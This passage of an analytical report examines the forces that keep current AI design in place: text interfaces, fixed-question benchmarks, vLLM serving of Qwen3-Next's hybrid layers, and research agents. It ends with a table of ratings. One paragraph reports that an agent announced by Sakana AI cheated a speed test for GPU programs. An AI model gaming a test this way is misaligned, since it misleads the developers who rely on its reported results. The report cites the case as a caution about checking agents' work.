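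Text interfaces therefore don't directly hold any of the four candidates in place, although customers notice when a model's behavior changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the older model back for paying subscribers. They missed its manner, which came largely from post-training. Users would probably complain less about a new architecture that reproduced the old model's behavior than about a change in behavior alone.

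The interface does require any successor to understand ordinary language and follow instructions. So far, only pretraining on text followed by post-training has produced competitive systems that can do this, which gives that training sequence some indirect protection. An agent that learned entirely from its own experience, as Ineffable Intelligence hopes to build, would have to learn human language before it could replace a chatbot.

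Benchmarks work in a similar way. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that benchmarks and particular types of model can reinforce each other, since influential tests help determine which methods researchers pursue. Any architecture can take a question-and-answer test, but most such tests give every model the same questions and do not let it learn from one to the next. This favours models whose weights are fixed at release, because a system gets no credit for improving with use.

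### Serving software built around keys and values

Behind the text interface, a supplier needs software that runs the model for many customers at once. Much of this software manages the keys and values that attention stores. vLLM, a widely used open-source program released in 2023, divides them into blocks, normally of 16 tokens each. It assigns a conversation another free block as the text grows, so it need not reserve memory in advance for the longest possible text.

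Qwen3-Next did not fit this arrangement, because three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet instead of attention. Each attention layer stores 2 KiB per token, so a block of 16 tokens takes 32 KiB. Each Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB for the whole conversation, regardless of length. When vLLM's developers added support for the model in September 2025, they made vLLM enlarge the attention blocks to match the memory size of the Gated DeltaNet blocks. By these figures, each attention block then holds about 512 tokens. The developers also had to bring in special low-level code for Gated DeltaNet.

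They postponed better support for reusing shared text. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions, so a server saves work by processing them once. With attention, two requests that first differ at token 5,001 can share the keys and values of the first 5,000 tokens. A recurrent layer keeps only its current memory, which reflects all the text processed so far. The server can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy of the memory at that point.

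These copies can cancel the saving that made the hybrid attractive. Qwen3-Next's recurrent layers hold 36 MiB in total. If the server saves a copy every 512 tokens, the copies add

36 MiB / 512 = 72 KiB

per token of saved text. The attention layers add another 24 KiB, which makes 96 KiB, exactly as much as if all 48 layers used attention. Saving fewer copies uses less memory but forces the server to repeat more work.

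A similar difficulty arises when a server speeds up generation by guessing several tokens and having the model check them together. If the model rejects the third guess, the server can discard an attention layer's keys and values from that point on. A recurrent layer has already mixed the rejected tokens into its memory, so the server needs a copy of that memory from before the error. Checking four guesses could require four extra copies, or 144 MiB per conversation, unless the server recomputes the memory.

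MiniMax cited these problems, among others, when it returned to full attention. They are switching costs that fall mostly on the first developers to change. Once vLLM could serve one model with recurrent layers, the next developer could reuse much of that work. The rise of hybrids in 2026 fits this explanation, though longer texts also gave developers a stronger reason to switch.

Serving software therefore helped keep full attention in place for a time and now does so less. The difficulty of adopting a new architecture also depends on how a developer distributes its models. A company that publishes weights needs other people's programs to support the new architecture, while a company that sells only a service can rewrite its own serving software along with the model. So an unusual design could appear first in a closed service, where the text interface would hide it from outsiders.

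### Whether research agents lower the cost of core changes

If AI agents can write this code and run the experiments, core changes should become easier to make. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

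This pattern is unhelpful to anyone who wants to replace the token mixer. Monitoring a training run is similar work for any architecture, so the agents' success at it makes every design cheaper to train, including the present one. A new mixer specifically requires someone to write serving code, and the agents fail at that task three times in four.

Failure matters less when a developer can check the result and try again. If attempts were independent, eight of them would produce at least one success

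1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90

or 90 per cent of the time. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. Repeated attempts also cost money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some used as much as $23,000.

Low-level code is easier to check than most research, because a developer can compare its output with that of a slower program known to be correct. But the check has to be sound. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that an agent had made GPU programs 10 to 100 times as fast, but soon admitted that the agent had found a way to cheat the test.

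More reliable results came from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025. This agent writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. It sped up one of Gemini's matrix multiplication routines by 23 per cent on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. It also sped up a program that computes attention by up to 32.5 per cent. The first improvement could help any design that multiplies matrices of similar shapes, but the second helps only designs with attention, so it raises the standard that a replacement for attention has to meet.

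Agents have also searched for new architectures. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues described ASI-Arch, an automated system that ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 linear attention designs that they considered state of the art. If each experiment tested a design with a 5 per cent chance of beating the standard by luck, about 89 would appear to be improvements for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues retested promising designs on larger models, which reduces this problem, but even the larger models had only a few hundred million parameters.

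ASI-Arch searched for token mixers while keeping the network's other main parts, and it trained every candidate by gradient descent. It is good evidence that agents can produce many variants of one core component, but little evidence about whether they would find a replacement for the whole arrangement, because nobody asked them to look for one.

People and AI agents have both worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. Early records came mainly from changes in architecture, and later ones more often from optimisers and low-level code, much as Murmann and Frenken would expect once a core has settled. Four records between late 2025 and early 2026 credited an AI agent alongside a person. One improved how work is divided among processors and adjusted how the network skips over layers, and two others made low-level code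 faster. Because the contest rewards small gains in training time, agents have little reason to attempt a design that would first need months of development.

The effect on lock-in depends on which costs the agents reduce. The developer in the earlier example spends $500 million a year on its models and could save $100 million over two years by adopting a rival design, but switching would cost $300 million. If agents cut the switching cost to $75 million, switching pays. Suppose they also make the existing design 8 per cent cheaper to train and run. If the rival cannot use that improvement, as with faster attention code, its advantage shrinks to $20 million over two years and the developer should stay. If the rival can use it too, as with faster matrix multiplication, its advantage is still $92 million and the developer should switch.

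Agents also do not remove the need for large training runs. MiniMax found some of its hybrid's weaknesses only at larger scale, and more programming would not have revealed them in a small model. Agents may also favour familiar designs, since they learned to program from public code in which attention is far more common than its alternatives. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies as AI systems take over more software production, though she is concerned with who controls the means of producing software, not with model architectures.

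On present evidence, agents probably improve the existing design faster than they find new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early "No", based on a test called InnovationEval. But this could change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) lists "self-improving kernel agents", which would write low-level code for its chips, among the challenges the company expects as it grows. A direct test would give agents a token mixer that no serving program supports and measure how much time they save a human team in getting it ready for customers. If they came to save a large amount of time, serving software would do much less to keep attention in place than it does now.

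The table rates how strongly each force resists change at each level in late 2026. The ratings are this report's own judgements, not measurements.

| Force | Neural networks | Gradient descent | Transformer | Training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for matrix multiplication | Strong, for networks with large matrices | Weak | Weak, since many rivals use the same operations | None |
| Transformer-only chips | Little so far | None | Potentially strong, but little so far | None |
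| Software that computes gradients automatically | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Text interfaces | None | None | None | Weak, because a successor must follow instructions |
| Benchmarks with fixed questions | None | None | None | Moderate, because they favour weights that stop changing at release |
| Serving software for keys and values | Weak | None | Moderate for full attention, and falling | None |
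| Research agents | Weak | Weak | Probably moderate now, but could reverse | Unclear |
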